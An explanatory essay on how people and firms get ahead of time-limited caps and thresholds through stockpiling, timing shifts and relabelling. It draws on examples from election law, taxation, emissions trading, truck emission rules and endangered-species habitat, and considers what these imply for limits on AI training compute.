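# Stockpiling Ahead of Time-Limited Caps and Thresholds, and What It Means for AI Compute Rules

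## What time-windowed limits are and how people get ahead of them

Many laws and regulations limit how much of an activity a person or organisation may carry out within a set period. British election law limits what a political party may spend in the year before a general election, and aviation rules limit the hours a pilot may fly in a month and in a year. People who know when the period starts and ends can plan around the limit. They can buy supplies before it starts, delay a bill until after it ends, or classify an activity as something the rule doesn't cover. AI developers could plan around limits on computation in the same ways, though they would stockpile trained models or chips.

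### Windows, caps and thresholds

The measurement window is the period over which a rule adds up an activity before comparing the total with the limit. A fixed window has set start and end dates, and the count returns to zero when it closes. A rolling window always covers the most recent period of a set length, so the oldest activity drops out of the total as new activity is added. Other rules use a cumulative count that never resets, such as all the computation ever used to train one AI model.

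Flight-time rules show how much the choice between a calendar window and a rolling one matters. The Civil Aviation Authority's *ORO.FTL.210 Flight times and duty periods* limits airline crew members in the UK to 900 flight hours in any calendar year, 1,000 in any 12 consecutive calendar months and 100 in any 28 consecutive days. Without the 1,000-hour limit, a pilot who flew little in the spring and then worked at the 28-day maximum from July to the following June could log about 1,300 hours in those twelve months. Only about 650 of those hours would fall in each calendar year, below the 900-hour limit. The 1,000-hour limit prevents this because its window does not reset on 1 January.

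In UK election law, the regulated period is the time before a vote during which spending counts towards a limit. According to the Institute for Government's *How is election spending regulated in the UK?*, the period for parties runs for the 365 days before polling day. For the general election of 4 July 2024, it began on 6 July 2023, and a party contesting all 632 seats in Great Britain could spend just over £34 million in it. Because the period is counted back from polling day, it has usually begun before anyone outside government can be sure of its start date. That makes it hard for a party to place an order in the last week before spending counts. But statute sets the date of ordinary elections to the Scottish Parliament, so a party can work out years ahead when the four-month regulated period will begin.

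The pilots' limits are caps, which forbid going above a level, whereas a threshold only triggers duties once someone passes it. For example, HMRC, the UK tax authority, requires a business to register for value added tax, a tax on sales, when its turnover exceeds £90,000 in any rolling 12-month period. At the end of each month, the owner adds up the last twelve months of sales and, if the total is above £90,000, has 30 days to register. The business may keep growing. Zero-rated sales count towards turnover, so a bookshop with sales of £95,000 must register even though the tax rate on books is zero.

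### Flows and stocks

Spending per year and computation per month are flows, amounts that build up over a period. Cash in the bank, leaflets in a warehouse and chips in a data centre are stocks, amounts that exist at a moment. The IMF's *Flows, Stocks, and Accounting Rules*, a chapter of its manual on government statistics, ties the two together in one line:

S₁ = S₀ + F

Here S₀ is the stock at the start of the period, S₁ the stock at the end, and F the net flow in between. This equation shows most of the problem with time-windowed limits. A cap on purchases during the window limits F but not S₀, so anyone who starts with a large stock has more available than the cap suggests. A limit on the stock itself, such as a cap on how many chips a company may hold, also covers what the company bought earlier, unless lawmakers exempt existing holdings.

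### An invented campaign

Stockpiling means acquiring or producing something before a limit applies in order to use it once the limit is in force. For example, an election campaign with a spending cap of 100 might print leaflets worth 60 in the week before the cap starts, then hand them out while the cap applies and still spend the full 100.

In the final week, the campaign runs advertisements costing 20 and arranges to be invoiced and to pay after the window closes. This is a timing shift, which means moving an activity, or the entry that records it, across the edge of a window without changing its total. Finally, the campaign holds a rally costing 10 and records it as a staff meeting. This is reclassification, which means labelling or organising an activity so that the rule doesn't count it.

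The campaign has now used 190 units of campaigning under a cap of 100. Whether it has broken the cap depends on when the rule counts an item.

| Item | Counted when bought | Counted when paid for | Counted when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spending (100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leaflets printed and paid for before the window, handed out in it (60) | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Advertisements ordered and run in the window, paid for after it (20) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
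| Rally entered as a staff meeting (10) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total against a cap of 100 | 120 | 100 | 180 |

A limit that counts spending by payment date covers none of these items. Counting by purchase date covers the advertisements but not the leaflets, and counting by date of use covers both. Changing the date would not bring the rally under the limit, because the problem there is how it is labeled.

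In government accounting, the IMF distinguishes four bases for dating a purchase: when the buyer commits to it, when economic value changes hands (the accrual basis), when payment falls due, and when cash moves. The IMF's manual adopts the accrual basis, but even then physical goods have two dates, because the buyer acquires them when ownership changes and may hold them in inventory long before using them. Services normally have no such gap, because accountants record them as the supplier provides them. A campaign can therefore stockpile leaflets but not an evening of telephone canvassing.

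Britain counts a party's campaign spending by when the party uses what it bought. Under section 79 of the *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000*, property, services or facilities that a party buys in advance for use during the regulated period count towards its limit. If the use straddles the opening date, the party counts an appropriate share of the cost. The official notes to the Act give billboard advertising as an example. The Institute for Government's statement that all spending before 6 July 2023 was unregulated for the 2024 election is therefore true only where the party had used up what it bought by then. Leaflets printed in June 2023 and delivered by volunteers the following spring would have counted.

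The boundary between what counts and what does not is less strict. A British party must include the cost of rallies in its return, but not the cost of its annual conference. It can also leave out staff costs, which candidates and non-party campaigners must declare. Spotlight on Corruption's *Why we need stronger spending rules for political parties at elections* (2026) also lists security, office costs and material sent only to party members as exclusions. A party can therefore have its own employees do work that would count if an outside agency did it, so it has little need to mislabel its spending.

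Whether a limit has started to apply can depend on a label. According to an older draft article by the ACE Project, an online reference work on elections, British politicians used to postpone their formal nomination, which triggered the candidate's spending limit. Until then they could "nurse" a constituency, as long as they called themselves "prospective" parliamentary candidates.

### Lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion

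Tax law has the most developed vocabulary for judging such conduct. The United Nations' *Revision of the Manual for Negotiation of Bilateral Tax Treaties* (2011) describes evasion as escaping a legal obligation by fraudulent or other illegal means, such as hiding income or claiming false expenses. Avoidance is the use of legal means to reduce what a person would otherwise owe, often by exploiting a weakness or ambiguity in the law. Two of the manual's four basic avoidance techniques closely resemble the campaign's manoeuvres. Deferring a liability is a timing shift, and re-characterising an item so that it attracts a lower rate is reclassification. Another technique, moving income from a highly taxed person to a lightly taxed one, resembles a group dividing an activity among its members so that each stays below a limit.

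In practice the line is blurred. The United Nations manual places criminal fraud at one end of a continuum and successful tax planning at the other. Civil fraud and schemes that involve no fraud but are disallowed by a court or an anti-avoidance statute fall in between. HMRC's *Avoidance Handling Process* uses the word avoidance more narrowly, for "bending the rules" to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended, and treats the use of a relief for its intended purpose as planning. The broader sense is more useful for limits of all kinds because it separates lawful from unlawful conduct without settling whether the lawful conduct is objectionable.

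By that test, the campaign's leaflets are lawful under any rule that counts purchases. Under a rule that counts use, they take up 60 of the 100 allowed, so the campaign would have to declare them and cut other spending to stay within the cap. The late invoice is lawful if the rule counts payments and the agency actually bills in arrears, but it becomes evasion if somebody falsifies a date. The rally is the worst of the three, because the campaign falsely recorded a public meeting as a staff meeting.

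Most stockpiling is lawful. Courts in most countries accept that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less, and the manual cites Lord Tomlin's 1936 judgment in the Duke of Westminster's case as the classic British statement of this principle. Many courts will disregard a transaction that has no business purpose, but that doctrine is of little use against stockpiling because the buyer wants the goods, as the campaign wanted its leaflets. Lawmakers who object to early buying generally have to write the rule so that early purchases count toward the limit.

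### Computation as the thing a rule counts

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a large body of data. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take a little over five weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and longer in practice because chips in use fall short of their rated speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks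 AI development, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run it knows of. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

A compute threshold attaches legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing for dangerous abilities, to models whose training compute passes a set level. The level is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and was 10²⁶ in a US executive order that has since been revoked. Both count the cumulative compute used to train a single model. Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, partly because they are hard to dodge, since a developer who cuts training compute will generally get a weaker model. That argument is good when the count never resets, but it doesn't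 carry over to a cap on FLOP per month or per year, because the developer can do the same computation at a different time.

Regulators can also limit capacity, as the same executive order did in a small way by requiring reports on computing clusters above a certain speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both companies rented nearly all of it from cloud providers. A limit on how many chips a company can own would therefore fall mainly on the cloud providers.

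A limit's effect also depends on which computation counts as training. OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and development, which includes training, and inference, which means running finished models for users. A rule that counted only training would leave out the inference half. Regulators would also have to decide how to classify cases such as a finished model that spends a month generating text to train the next one. There is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from broad data, while the EU's count also includes later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

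Computing time, like canvassing time, cannot be stored, so a developer expecting a monthly cap on FLOP gains nothing by leaving machines idle beforehand. Extra chips will not help much either if the developer's existing chips are already enough to reach the cap. But chips last, and so does what they produce. If the coming rule restricts chip purchases, the developer can stockpile chips. If it restricts computation, the best course may be to run the machines hard before the window opens and enter it with a finished model. That model embodies carried-over compute, meaning computation done before a window opens whose product someone uses during the window.

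Elections have an equivalent in voter data, such as canvassing records, which parties keep after the canvassing is done. The UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life observed in 2021, in a passage that Spotlight on Corruption quotes, that activity 18 months before an election might still affect the result, partly because parties build up datasets over time and use them to target digital campaigning.

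Training runs can also last long enough to cross the start or end of a window. Epoch AI finds that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. If a nine-month run began six months before an annual cap took effect and proceeded at a steady pace, two-thirds of its compute would not count toward the cap, and the developer could use the finished model while the cap was in force.

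## Theory and laboratory experiments: when acting early pays

Someone who buys before a limit takes effect avoids the limit's cost, but ties up money, pays for storage and loses whatever spoils before use. Stockpiling is worthwhile when it costs less than the limit would.

### The cost of a stored unit

Suppose a good has the same price P now and later. Keeping a unit for a year costs interest at a rate r and storage at a rate s, both as shares of the price, and a share d of the stock decays before anyone uses it. To end up with one usable unit, the buyer has to start with 1 ÷ (1 − d) units. If the limit adds an amount L to the cost of obtaining one more unit while it applies, buying early pays when

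P × (1 + r + s) ÷ (1 − d) < P + L

If a unit's price is 100, interest and storage each add 5% over the year, and 30% of the stock decays, the buyer spends 110 on each unit purchased. Each usable unit then costs 110 ÷ 0.7, or about 157, so buying early pays only if the limit adds more than about 57.

Under a tax, L is the tax itself, and under a cap with tradable permits, it is the price of a permit. If buyers cannot pay to exceed a cap, L is the benefit, net of the price, that a buyer loses by having one unit fewer. That benefit shrinks as the stockpile grows, because the buyer puts the first stored units to the most valuable uses. The buyer therefore keeps stockpiling until L falls to the extra cost of a stored unit, which is 57 in the example. If many buyers stockpile at once, they also push up today's price, and some of them will stop sooner.

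Decay includes obsolescence. A leaflet is still legible after a year but may name a candidate who has withdrawn, and a stored AI model loses value as competitors release better ones. The table shows how much the benefit of acting early depends on decay, holding time and certainty.

| Situation | Cost of a usable unit | Limit must add more than |
|---|---|---|
| Held for a year, 30% decay | 157 | 57 |
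| Held for a year, no decay | 110 | 10 |
| Held for six months, decay at 30% a year | 125 | 25 |
| Held for two years, decay at 30% a year | 245 | 145 |
| Held for a year, 30% decay, even odds that the limit never takes effect | 157 | 114 |

In the last row, there is a one-in-two chance that the goods will be worth only their ordinary price, so the limit would have to raise their value by twice as much to justify the purchase.

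A known start date encourages stockpiling because the buyer can wait until the last few weeks before it and so hold the goods for less time. Someone who has to guess the date must either buy early and pay to hold the goods for longer or risk missing it. Even with a known date, the buyer still has to hold the goods until they are needed. Leaflets printed just before a year-long window are nearly a year old if they are handed out in its final month. Stockpiling for the whole of a long window is therefore expensive if the goods decay.

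Long notice matters because suppliers can deliver only so much each month, so a buyer with more time can collect more. It doesn't make any unit cheaper to hold. How much notice is useful depends on how fast the goods decay. If the limit adds 30 to the value of a unit, goods that decay at 30% a year are worth storing for a little under seven months, while goods that do not decay are worth storing for three years. A buyer who can get 10 units a month would gather at most about 70 of the perishable goods for use on opening day, but 360 of the durable ones.

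### Timing shifts, relabelling and real change

People can often act ahead of a rule without storing anything. An investor who meant to sell shares in January, for example, can sell them in December. Timing shifts like this should therefore be common, and in taxation they are. In *Tax Systems* (2002), Joel Slemrod, an economist at the University of Michigan, set out a hierarchy of responses to taxes, based largely on American reforms of the 1980s. Changes in the timing of transactions ranked highest, followed by moving income between tax categories and other accounting or "renaming" responses. Changes in how much people work, save and invest were much smaller.

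Some of the evidence on timing comes from the Tax Reform Act of 1986, which raised the top rate on long-term capital gains, the profits from selling assets such as shares, from 20% to 28% at the start of 1987. A top-rate investor who sold before New Year saved $80 of tax on every $1,000 of gain. According to Slemrod's *High-Income Families and the Tax Changes of the 1980s* (1996), Americans realised 96.3% more gains in 1986 than in 1985. Studies that follow the same taxpayers over several years find that the temporary response to a change in the capital gains rate is much larger than the permanent one. Researchers have also found timing effects in stock option exercises, foreign investment, marriages and births. Estate tax returns suggest a small effect on when people die, though Slemrod acknowledged that some families may only have changed the reported date.

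The same Act also led many businesses to relabel corporate income as personal income. An American company can be a C corporation, which pays corporate tax on its profits, or, if it qualifies, an S corporation, whose owners pay personal income tax on them. Congress cut the top personal rate from 50% to 28% but the corporate rate only from 46% to 34%, so the top personal rate fell below the corporate rate for the first time since the federal income tax began. S corporations filed 22% of all corporate tax returns in 1985 and 42% in 1990. Growth in their profits accounted for about a fifth of the rise in the reported income of the richest 0.5% of taxpayers between 1984 and 1990, and much of that growth was probably income previously reported on corporate returns.

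This kind of relabelling can easily be mistaken for real growth. The economist Martin Feldstein had followed individual taxpayers from 1985 to 1988 and estimated a very strong response to the 1986 rate cuts. Slemrod pointed out that Feldstein's top income class had only 57 members. One of them accounted for nearly half of the class's growth in S corporation income, having gone from about $5,000 to over $3 million. That taxpayer may have had a spectacular success, or may have owned part of a large company that changed its tax status.

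The hierarchy is limited as evidence because much of it rests on one country and one unusually sweeping reform. Don Fullerton, commenting on Slemrod's 1996 chapter, argued that people had responded less to the new rates than to the new structure of the tax, meaning what fell into each category and how the law treated the categories relative to each other. If Fullerton was right, how much relabelling a limit provokes depends on where lawmakers draw its boundaries, perhaps more than on how tight it is. Slemrod made the related argument that governments can reduce avoidance through enforcement and a broader tax base, but have little control over how tax affects people's willingness to work.

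Stockpiling goods is also a timing response, but storage and decay make it more expensive than selling shares a month early. The capital gains rush is therefore a poor guide to how many leaflets or chips people would stockpile.

### The green paradox

Owners of oil, gas and coal face the early-purchase problem as sellers. Fuel left in the ground costs almost nothing to store and does not decay, so the owner compares keeping it there with selling it now and investing the money. If governments announce future taxes or restrictions on fuel, the fuel in the ground loses value and the owner has a reason to sell sooner. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn named this the green paradox, because a policy meant to cut emissions may increase them before it takes full effect. In a short article of that name, Sinn (2009) compared such a policy to an "announced expropriation".

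Sinn (2015), in a longer paper also called *The Green Paradox*, stated the condition more exactly. It depends on the price wedge, which is the amount by which a policy would lower the price producers receive in a given year if they kept to their old extraction plans. If the present value of that wedge (its worth in today's money) rises over time, producers extract sooner. If it stays constant, they keep to those plans, and if it falls, they extract later.

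Suppose interest is 5% and a tax takes 10 from the price of a barrel this year. If the tax will take 10.50 next year, its present value is 10, and the owner gains nothing by moving a sale. If it will take 20 next year, its present value is about 19, so selling now saves 9. If it will stay at 10, its present value is about 9.50, and the owner does slightly better by waiting. A limit announced now for a later date creates no wedge until it starts, so under Sinn's assumptions it always gives owners some reason to sell sooner.

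One of those assumptions is that owners will eventually extract everything. If the remaining deposits become so expensive to reach that some are never worth extracting, a permanent fall in demand leaves more fuel in the ground. Emissions may still rise for a while, which economists call a weak green paradox, but total emissions fall. A cheap and unlimited clean substitute would have a similar effect. Sinn doubted that wind and solar power could be that substitute because storing their output was so expensive, though he made that judgement before battery prices fell steeply. *Fossil Fuel Extraction and Climate Policy* (Österle, 2012) found that a higher initial tax makes the paradox less likely when owners have to search for new deposits.

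Other changes in the economy can also cancel most of the effect. In the model from *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), firms learn ten periods in advance that renewable energy will become 5% more productive. They start investing in renewables at once and let their fossil fuel equipment run down, so demand for fuel falls before the improvement arrives. Extraction rises slightly, but emissions hardly change. The announcement concerns a technology rather than a legal limit, though both can lower the future value of fuel.

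Sinn's evidence was mostly circumstantial. Oil prices in 2015 were about the same in real terms as in early 1979, despite decades of economic growth. Germany, which had a powerful green party, held under 2% of the world's lignite but accounted for 17% of worldwide lignite extraction. Oil prices and lignite mining have many other causes, and Sinn acknowledged that owners in the Middle East may have pumped faster because they feared ordinary expropriation. Later field estimates give the idea more support. For example, Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, calculate that passing a US climate bill debated in 2009 and 2010 would have raised current world oil consumption by 2–4%.

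Sinn concluded that only a worldwide cap on quantities would work, because it would limit how much could be burned however eager owners were to sell. But the limit would apply only once the cap took effect, so if governments announced it five years ahead, owners would have five years to sell before then.

### Permit banking

In emissions trading, a regulator issues a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of pollution, and firms buy and sell them. Many schemes let firms bank permits, or save unused ones for later years. Regulators allow this because each further cut in pollution usually costs a firm more than the last, so moderate cuts every year are cheaper than none now and drastic ones later. A permit costs nothing to store and does not decay, so the only cost of buying one early is the interest the firm gives up. Firms therefore bank permits when they expect the price to rise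 at least as fast as the interest rate.

Banking resembles stockpiling, but it leaves total emissions over all the years unchanged. A banked permit comes out of an earlier year's cap, so a firm that uses it later has already polluted less. Goods bought before any limit existed never counted towards one, so they add to the total. The timing of banked emissions can still matter, depending on the pollutant. Cason (2010), in *What Can Laboratory Experiments Teach Us About Emissions Permit Market Design?*, noted that the date of a greenhouse gas emission makes little difference, because the gas accumulates in the atmosphere. With ground-level ozone or discharges into a river, a burst of saved-up pollution can do harm that the same amount spread over several years would not.

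Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2011), in *An experimental analysis of compliance in dynamic emissions markets*, tested whether people would bank permits ahead of a cut they could foresee. After a two-hour training session, 72 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst played in groups of eight. Each student ran a firm that needed one permit for each unit of a fictitious product it made, and could trade permits with the others. A group received 68 permits in each of the first three periods and 16 in each of the last three. With 252 permits in all, the efficient plan was to make 42 units in every period, which meant saving 26 permits a period before the cut. The students came very close to this plan, as their bank grew by about 26 permits a period before the cut and shrank by about 27 a period after it.

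Every student played under three kinds of enforcement. In one, the software made cheating impossible. In the other two, students reported their own production, and the experimenters audited each report with a probability of either 70% or 35%. Students understated production in 27% of reports under the weaker auditing and 8% under the stronger. Each unreported unit left one more permit in the bank, and that permit's expected value was well above the expected penalty, so it is perhaps surprising that cheating wasn't more common. Students saved permits before the cut in much the same way under all three kinds of enforcement.

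However, the instructions told participants that the best way to use permits was to spread them out evenly, and an on-screen calculator worked out how. The experiment is good evidence that people can carry out a plan to save ahead of a limit, even in a busy market with weak policing, but it doesn't show how many would have thought of the plan themselves.

Other experiments have looked at what happens at the end of a compliance period. Regulators in Southern California had planned a market in which every permit expired on the same day each year. When researchers tested this rule in the laboratory, prices rose sharply in periods when emissions were unexpectedly high, because everyone needed permits before the deadline, and fell to almost nothing when emissions were low. The researchers then tried two types of permit, one expiring in December and the other in June, so that either could cover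 emissions at any time. Prices were much steadier, and the regulator adopted the idea. According to Cason, the evidence for this change came from a single pair of experimental sessions, which is little support for a rule covering a whole region.

Banking also steadies prices. In one session without banking in an experiment by Cason and Lata Gangadharan, prices fell by as much as 90% or rose by up to 50% near the end of a period, after traders learned their actual emissions. With banking the swings were much smaller, but more traders misreported their emissions, since each emission they hid left them a permit to use or sell later. Cason therefore suggests restricting banking where enforcement is weak.

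A regulator can also respond to the number of permits firms have banked. The EU's carbon market has a reserve that takes in permits when firms hold a large surplus and releases them when the surplus is small. *Price and Quantity "Collars" for Stabilizing Emissions Allowance Prices* (Holt and Shobe, 2015) compared a rule of this kind with a minimum and maximum price in an experiment with paid participants. The price limits made the market work better, and the quantity rule brought no comparable improvement.

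### The ratchet effect

So far the limit has been fixed in advance, but authorities often base it on past behaviour. People then have a reason to change what they do even if they have nothing to store. This is called the ratchet effect. In a planned economy, a factory that exceeds this year's target can expect a higher one next year, so a manager who could produce 120 units may produce only 100 to hide the factory's full capacity. Salespeople and piece-rate workers have the same reason to hold back.

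When firms get a larger allowance for more past activity, they have the opposite incentive. Suppose a regulator announces that it will cap each firm's yearly emissions at 80% of this year's level. A firm that emits an extra 10 units this year can then emit 8 more every year after that. The firm may therefore gain by running a plant at a loss for a few months, or by overstating its emissions if nobody checks.

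In *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999) ran the planned-economy version as an experiment in China. Subjects played planners and firms in a game where the planner could infer a firm's capacity from its output. The researchers compared students with managers who had dealt with planners in their own work, standard pay with pay five times as high, and neutral instructions with realistic ones that referred to planners and managers. In every treatment, play moved gradually towards, but never fully reached, a pooling equilibrium, in which efficient firms copy the low output of inefficient ones so that the planner cannot tell them apart. Higher pay significantly increased strategic play at the start, while realistic instructions increased it among the managers but had little effect on the students.

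Competition can remove the incentive to hold back. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2008) found a substantial ratchet effect when there was no competition for employers or workers. It almost disappeared when they introduced a labour market, whichever side the market favoured. A worker can threaten to leave an employer that exploits what it has learned, but a firm usually can't choose another regulator without moving abroad. The treatment without competition is therefore the better comparison for most legal limits.

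### Students, managers and firms

Most experiments on emissions trading use students, largely because of cost. Stranlund and colleagues paid an average of $25 a session, which would attract few compliance directors. The Chinese experiment suggests that students are reasonable substitutes for managers when studying how strategic behaviour develops, since the managers learned in a similar way, but they are less useful for predicting how much of it there will be. Managers played more strategically when the setting was familiar, and all firms face familiar settings and stakes far above five times a student's pay. For both reasons, experiments with students and neutral instructions probably understate how quickly firms would respond to a limit.

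The wording of instructions can also affect how honestly subjects report. Leigh Raymond and Cason told some subjects to imagine that they managed a power station burning fossil fuels, and gave others the same task in neutral terms. The subjects who heard the power station story reported their emissions truthfully less often, although Raymond and Cason had expected the environmental context to encourage honesty. The difference was about as large as the effect of doubling the audit rate from 25% to 50%. Cason concluded that researchers should recruit more environmental managers and other people from the regulated industries, and check laboratory findings against data from real markets.

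Using managers as subjects would not fix every problem. A firm that wants to stockpile has to raise money, find a warehouse and persuade a supplier to deliver in time, which may take months. In the Massachusetts experiment, a period lasted four minutes, and saved permits cost nothing to hold and never lost their usefulness. Its results therefore do not measure how quickly stockpiling falls as interest, storage and decay become more expensive.

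## Statistical studies of rushes before a start date

Outside the laboratory, researchers can't observe what people would have done if no limit had been coming. To measure a rush, they have to estimate that behavior and compare it with what people did.

### Excess before, shortfall after

Economists estimate what sales would have been without the rule, and call this the counterfactual path. Suppose a dealer normally sells 100 engines a month, and a rule that makes new engines more expensive starts on 1 January. The dealer sells 130 a month from October to December, then 70 a month from January to March, then 100 again. The excess before the date and the shortfall after it are both 90 engines, so the rule only made sales happen earlier. If sales had fallen only to 80 a month, the shortfall would have been 60, and the rush would have added 30 engines to the total.

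Net effect = excess before the date − shortfall after it

A researcher who simply compares December with January will conclude that the rule nearly halved sales, even though it had no lasting effect in the first example. Researchers can also mistake a lasting drop for a temporary one. If higher prices permanently reduce normal sales from 100 to 90 a month, a researcher who keeps measuring against 100 will count ten missing sales a month as purchases moved forward into the rush, and the total error will grow with every month included.

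The results depend heavily on how researchers estimate what would have happened without the rule. Some project past activity forward, adjusting for influences such as economic growth, but this works badly if something else changes at the same time. Others use a comparison group that the rule doesn't cover, though that group may react too. Where a rule has no start date, researchers can compare people at high risk of coming under it with people at low risk, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike.

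### Share options before the 1993 tax rise

A share option gives an executive the right to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. For the usual type of option, US tax law treats the profit as ordinary income in the year the option is exercised, so the executive can choose the tax year. Bill Clinton campaigned on raising the top federal income tax rate, and in August 1993 Congress raised it from 31% to 39.6%, backdated to January. After the November 1992 election, executives had about eight weeks to take profits at the old rate, which saved them $86,000 on every $1 million of profit.

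Austan Goolsbee (2000), in *What Happens When You Tax the Rich?*, studied the pay of several thousand corporate executives from 1991 to 1995. The executives exercised far more options in 1992 and fewer in 1993, and those without options were six times less responsive to the tax change. In the short run, executives' taxable income fell by more than 1% for each 1% fall in the share of an extra dollar they could keep. After a year the figure was at most 0.4% and probably close to zero, so almost all of the fall in income was a timing shift. That fits Slemrod's hierarchy, which ranks timing as the strongest response to tax. The executives in the data may have produced as much as 20% of the change in wage and salary income among the million richest taxpayers, and one executive produced over 2%.

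The weak point is the counterfactual path. Goolsbee assumed that option profits would otherwise have followed a straight line, but share prices had just risen steeply. Hall and Liebman (2000), in *The Taxation of Executive Compensation*, collected data on the chief executives of 272 firms, with these averages in 1994 dollars:

| Year | Option profits taken | Value of options held on 1 January | Profits as a share of holdings |
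|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | $0.62m | $2.88m | 21% |
| 1991 | $0.55m | $2.69m | 20% |
| 1992 | $1.25m | $4.55m | 27% |
| 1993 | $0.74m | $4.30m | 17% |
| 1994 | $0.38m | $5.11m | 7% |

Profits more than doubled in 1992, but the executives also had far more to cash in. If they had cashed in the same share of their holdings as in 1991, their profits would still have risen to about $0.93 million, accounting for a little over half of the actual increase. The rest looks like a rush, and the low shares in 1993 and 1994 look like the drop that followed it. But chief executives also cashed in 27% of their holdings in 1987, when they had a reason to wait because the top tax rate was about to fall from 38.5% to 28%.

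Hall and Liebman first reproduced Goolsbee's result with their own data. Once they accounted for share prices and option holdings, the tax effect shrank to roughly a seventh of its original size and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, the margin of error was wide enough to include an effect almost as large as Goolsbee's. They also found no sign that executives had shifted option profits around the tax reforms of 1981 and 1986. Those reforms cut rates, so executives would have had to delay taking their profits, which is harder than taking them early because options expire. Some executives surely rushed in 1992, but Goolsbee probably overstated how much of that year's jump was due to tax.

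### Old engines before the 2007 truck rules

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised emission standards for heavy diesel engines from model year 2007, cutting permitted soot by 90% and nitrogen oxides by more than 90%. The agency expected the new equipment to add $3,230 to the price of a truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs, while industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000. Many hauliers also distrusted the unfamiliar technology. A company that bought before the change could keep running an old-standard truck for as long as it lasted.

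Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2018), in *Anticipation and environmental regulation*, estimated that truck companies bought 31,164 extra trucks ahead of the standard, followed by a slump of similar size. Their working paper (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) describes the method in more detail. They could not find a good comparison group, because Canada had adopted the same rules at the same time, Mexico followed within a year, and American car sales respond differently to the economy. They instead took monthly US sales of the heaviest class of truck from 1991 to 2015 and predicted each month's sales from economic output, the oil price, the season and the year. Sales were 4,452 a month above the prediction in the seven months before the start date, compared with average monthly sales of about 14,400, and 5,226 a month below it in the seven months after. The difference between the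 two figures was within the margin of error.

The paper describes this result as relatively stable, but it depends a good deal on the choice of seven months, which was made after seeing that the unexplained sales lasted between four and eight months on each side. With five months, the excess is about 11,000 trucks and the shortfall about 48,000. With six, the excess is about 44,000 and the shortfall 24,000. Oil prices also rose by 66% during 2007, and the paper acknowledges that the effect of this rise could not be fully separated from that of the rule.

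The start date, which Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins put in July 2007, is a more serious problem. By March 2007, *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge 2007) had already reported in the trade press that buyers had moved purchases from 2007 into 2006, that production had soared in 2006 and that manufacturers expected a bad year. If this is right, most of the seven "before" months came after the main rush. The statistical model also gives each year its own average, which would largely absorb a boom lasting throughout 2006.

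This may be why industry estimates are much higher. Smith and Lockridge cite analysts who put the rush at around 55,000 trucks. NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, cites a survey by the consultancy NERA that counted 104,077 extra purchases, beginning in 2005. Dealers have an interest in showing that emission rules disrupt their market, so the highest figure deserves some suspicion. There is good evidence that a rush occurred, but it could have involved from about 30,000 to 100,000 trucks.

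Even if the rise in sales before the start date exactly matched the drop afterward, the rush added pollution because each truck bought early ran on an old-standard engine for its whole life. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins estimate that the extra trucks caused up to $118 million in environmental damage, or about $3,800 each. The influx of new trucks partly offsets this damage by lowering freight rates and pushing the oldest and dirtiest vehicles into early retirement.

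### Timber before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in mature pine forests in the southern United States. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, a landowner may not damage the habitat of a listed species that lives on the land. Federal guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and protecting 200 acres could cost $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. But the owner may cut the trees until a woodpecker moves in. So the limit has no fixed start date, but an owner with woodpeckers nearby can see that it may be coming.

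Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, compared 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that government surveyors visited in 1984 and 1990. Owners cut 385 of them between the two visits. For each plot, the researchers counted the woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, and controlled for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner. With no colonies within 15 miles, a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being cut over the six years. With 171 colonies in that radius, which was typical of the areas where woodpeckers were most common, the chance was 50.9%. Owners in those areas also cut their trees about three years younger.

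Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that everyone cut slightly sooner. If one owner in ten cut at 40 years instead of 70, the average would fall by three years. One well-known landowner, Ben Cone, went from 80 years to 40. They estimate that owners cut between 5,090 and 15,144 extra acres, enough in ideal conditions for 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The region with the most woodpeckers had 371 colonies in 1990.

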